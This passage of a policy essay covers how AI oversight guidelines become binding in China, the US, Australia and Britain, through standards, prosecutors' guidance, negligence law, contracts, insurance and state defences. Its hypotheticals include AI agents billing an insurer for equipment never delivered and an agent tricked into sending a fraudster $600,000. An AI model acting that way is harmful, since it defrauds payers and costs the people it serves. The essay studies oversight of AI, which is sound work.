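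人民邮电报 adds that the drafters want to turn broad safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, as a legal basis for supervision and market access. A laboratory can test whether an agent waits for a person's approval before it makes a payment, but not whether the person approving payments in daily use will read each request. A standard built around such tests could therefore make the approval step compulsory and leave the quality of the approval to the company, although Anthropic's trial suggests that an approval step alone stops few dangerous actions.

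The public may also have less say than people would expect with a "standard". TC260 allowed two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026, for comments on its draft guide to how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). Chinese rules normally require at least 60 days for a compulsory national standard. But MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that the draft guide echoes the compulsory project. If the drafters carry over the guide's main choices, the longer consultation will come after companies have built their products around them.

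Companies may act before the text is final. In 2023, Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, according to Outlook India. A company that expects its regulator to make a recommendation compulsory has good reason to follow it early, because redesigning a product later costs more.

### What American prosecutors will ask

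On 3 December 2026, the day US officials met the signatories of the White House Accord, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence". The term here means artificial intelligence, which a presidential order of 29 September tells federal agencies to call "Super Intelligence" in certain official documents, as STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026) explains. The guidance therefore applies to a shop with a refund chatbot as well as to OpenAI.

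American prosecutors have long considered a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and what settlement to accept. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they look at the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the decision. Under that edition, they also ask how much humans are involved in a company's use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024).

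Under the new memo, which goes further, a company should be ready to tell prosecutors what its AI is authorised to do, what tools it uses to track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). In the Department's announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force behind the memo, summed up its expectations as limits on agents' authority, real-time monitoring and independent testing.

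The memo also cites the Accord for the view that companies should have rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. Prosecutors can now use the ideas in that voluntary promise when they question a company that never signed it, such as a bank or trucking firm.

Suppose two medical suppliers each use an AI agent to bill a public health insurer, and both agents begin to charge for equipment that patients never received. At the first supplier, an employee compares 50 bills a week with the delivery records. She finds the false bills in the third week, and the supplier repays the money and reports itself. At the second, software raises alerts from the first day, but a manager switches them off because there are too many.

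Neither supplier planned the false bills, and according to the memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Smalley reports that timely detection and self-reporting count strongly in a company's favour, so the first supplier can expect credit for its weekly check even though the check did not prevent the fraud. The second may have to answer for wilful blindness. It can't rely on having told the agent to obey the law, since the memo states that permissions and instructions "do not by themselves establish effectiveness".

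The memo would be hardest to apply to a third supplier that had never set up any alerts. Under a test the US Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that never thought to look may only have been careless, which isn't enough for many crimes. The third supplier would get no credit for good monitoring, but it might have less to explain than the second.

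The Department says the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, testing method or records. This leaves companies free to choose, but they can't know in advance what will satisfy a prosecutor. Prosecutors may also add to the guidance as AI develops, so the standard can change without a vote. The guidance matters only when prosecutors suspect a crime, and usually no one has committed a crime when an agent harms an applicant by wrongly refusing a loan.

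Two American regulators published their own guidance in November. The enforcement office of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices electricity and gas markets, recommends that traders regularly audit the strategies their AI systems produce and test them on past data. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) notes that a trader cannot excuse market manipulation by blaming the AI, and that an investigation can be long and expensive even when it finds nothing wrong. A trader who has kept good audit records could show them to the investigators.

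The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, issued a framework for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI, according to Crowell & Moring. A standard for examiners is more useful for human monitoring than one for prosecutors, because examiners can visit a bank before anything goes wrong.

### Evidence of reasonable care

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue for negligence, which usually means showing that the company took less care than a reasonable one would have. A guideline can help show what reasonable care looks like.

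In November 1960, an 18-year-old student in Illinois, Dorrence Darling, broke his leg playing football. A doctor put it in a plaster cast, and Darling's toes swelled, darkened and eventually went numb. Two weeks later he moved to another hospital, where surgeons had to amputate the leg below the knee. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the first hospital. The court held that the jury could reasonably find that nurses had not checked the circulation in his leg often enough, and had not told the hospital's management when the doctor didn't act.

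Darling's lawyers had shown the jury state regulations, the hospital's bylaws and voluntary accreditation standards. The court held that these texts did not settle what care the hospital owed, but could help the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known. A national guideline on AI could serve the same purpose. A company could hardly claim that nobody had thought of checking payments to new accounts if its government had recommended doing so two years earlier.

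The guideline would not settle whether the check was worth its cost. For that, American judges often refer to a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a missing human monitor. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man employed to look after it was away, and he had been gone for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if

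B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. He concluded that somebody should have been aboard during working hours.

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to return tenants' deposits. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that a fraudster tricks it into sending him $600,000, so the expected annual loss is $30,000. An employee to approve large transfers would cost $20,000 a year, so by Hand's formula the agency should hire one.

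But this form of the formula assumes that the precaution works. If she recognises 90 percent of fraudulent requests, she saves $27,000 a year on average and is worth her wages. If she approves by habit and catches only 13.6 percent, the rate in Anthropic's trial, she saves about $4,100. A court that accepted her presence as proof of care would then credit the agency with a precaution that barely works. The tenants' lawyers would do better to ask for her response times than for the agency's written policy.

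A negligence claim gives the person harmed a more direct remedy than the other routes, but it is slow and uncertain. The agency learns what care it owed only after the money is gone, and a second jury may decide differently. Officials might also write vaguer guidelines if they expect lawyers to turn each recommendation into a minimum duty.

### Buyers and insurers

A customer can make a guideline binding by putting it in a contract. In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published recommended security measures for sensitive government data on contractors' computers. The Pentagon wrote them into its contracts and told suppliers to have them in place by the end of 2017. NIST had no power to punish anyone, but the government can sue a supplier for fraud if the supplier claims payment while falsely promising to follow the measures.

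The Georgia Institute of Technology's case shows how a recommendation can acquire a deadline, a score and a penalty without a legislature voting on any of them. Members of the university's cybersecurity compliance team reported it. In a suit filed in 2024, the Justice Department alleged that a university laboratory had gone without antivirus software and that the university had given the Pentagon a false score for its security. The university's research arm settled for $875,000 in 2025, without a court ruling on the claims.

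A ministry that buys an AI agent could enforce human monitoring by refusing to pay unless the supplier shows approval records and the results of tests with planted errors. China's agent policy encourages state bodies to buy agents for some purposes, so its officials have an opportunity to ask for this. Australia has gone part of the way. According to Sibenco, an Australian advisory firm, federal agencies there must follow a policy on responsible AI, while companies have only voluntary guidance.

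Insurers usually impose requirements through the application form. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on its customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services. The manufacturer had stated on its application that it required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for access to important accounts. Travelers said it had found this protection only on the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

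An insurer could ask a company whether a person approves its AI agents' payments to new accounts. The company would then have a strong reason to answer truthfully, but little reason to do more than the insurer asks about. The insurer may instead decide that the risk is too hard to price and exclude AI from the policy. It would then have no reason to care how the company monitors its agents.

Contracts bind only those who sign them. A company that doesn't sell to the state can ignore the state's purchasing terms. If an AI agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person usually can't enforce a contract between the lender and its insurer. The public normally doesn't get to comment on the terms either.

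### A legal defence for following NIST

NIST also publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a 2024 supplement on generative AI. Texas rewards companies that use the supplement. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot fix.

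A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement or another recognised framework. A company that adopted such a framework on paper but never reviewed its systems would not qualify on this ground, though the defence also covers violations discovered in certain other ways.

The reward is small in practice. Because the act mostly covers intentional conduct, an honest company with a badly supervised agent is unlikely to break it. The company also gets 60 days' notice to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue. Under NIST's framework, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but the framework doesn't specify how closely anyone should watch, so a Texas lender could qualify by having someone review every loan or only a monthly sample.

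Outside Texas's courts, the defence doesn't help. STL.News points out that following NIST's framework is no promise against federal prosecution.

The Texan defence doesn't help people whom an AI system harms, but they lose little by it, since only the attorney general can enforce the act. They can lose more under a broader defence. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, including NIST's, a defence when customers sue over a data breach. Some customers who lost money will be unable to recover it because the company had a good programme. Legislators may consider that fair if it leads to fewer breaches, even though the companies benefit at those customers' expense.

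Such defences also depend on the state law surviving. In January 2026 the attorney general set up a group mainly to challenge state AI laws, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The newer task force behind the December memo has since taken over that group's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. So the same body tells companies to monitor their AI and coordinates lawsuits that could remove state rules on it. If a court struck down a state's AI law, the defence would disappear along with the offence, and a company that had adopted NIST's framework only for the defence would have less reason to continue.

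### Australia turned back and Britain has waited

Australia came close to making its guidance compulsory. On 5 September 2024, the government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten guardrails, and on the same day proposed ten very similar mandatory ones for developers and deployers in high-risk settings. The fifth guardrail, which was the same in both sets, called for human control or intervention to achieve meaningful oversight. A company could prepare for the proposed law by following the voluntary standard.

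In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the compulsory guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 then set the guardrails aside and relied on existing laws and the regulators who enforce them. A reasonable argument for this is that a bank that lends unfairly can already break the law whether or not it uses AI. But general laws mostly apply to the harm itself, while the fifth guardrail would have required someone to be able to step in before it happened.

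The "Australian Standards for AI" that the prime minister announced in July 2026 are mainly for large data centres, according to Sibenco, and cover matters such as electricity, water and location. The voluntary guidance is still the main benchmark for companies that build or use AI. A company that hired overseers in 2024 because it expected a law has since needed another reason to keep paying them.

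Britain has taken even longer to decide. In 2023 its government published five principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them, expecting to pass a law later that would require regulators to take account of them. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation on the most powerful models. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) was still calling for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

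The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament, describes the present law as patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others, so some people who are harmed will have no way to get redress. The committee lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, along with a lack of transparency and of effective remedies.

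Those limits matter in Britain because data protection law gives people extra safeguards against important decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. An employer that adds a manager to approve an AI system's dismissals may argue that the safeguards no longer apply. If the manager approves them by habit, the worker has to show that the manager's involvement wasn't meaningful, and the evidence is in the employer's records.

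The committee also objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. If a government made a guideline written for deployers compulsory without changing it, a small employer would be responsible for monitoring an agent that only the developer can fully inspect.
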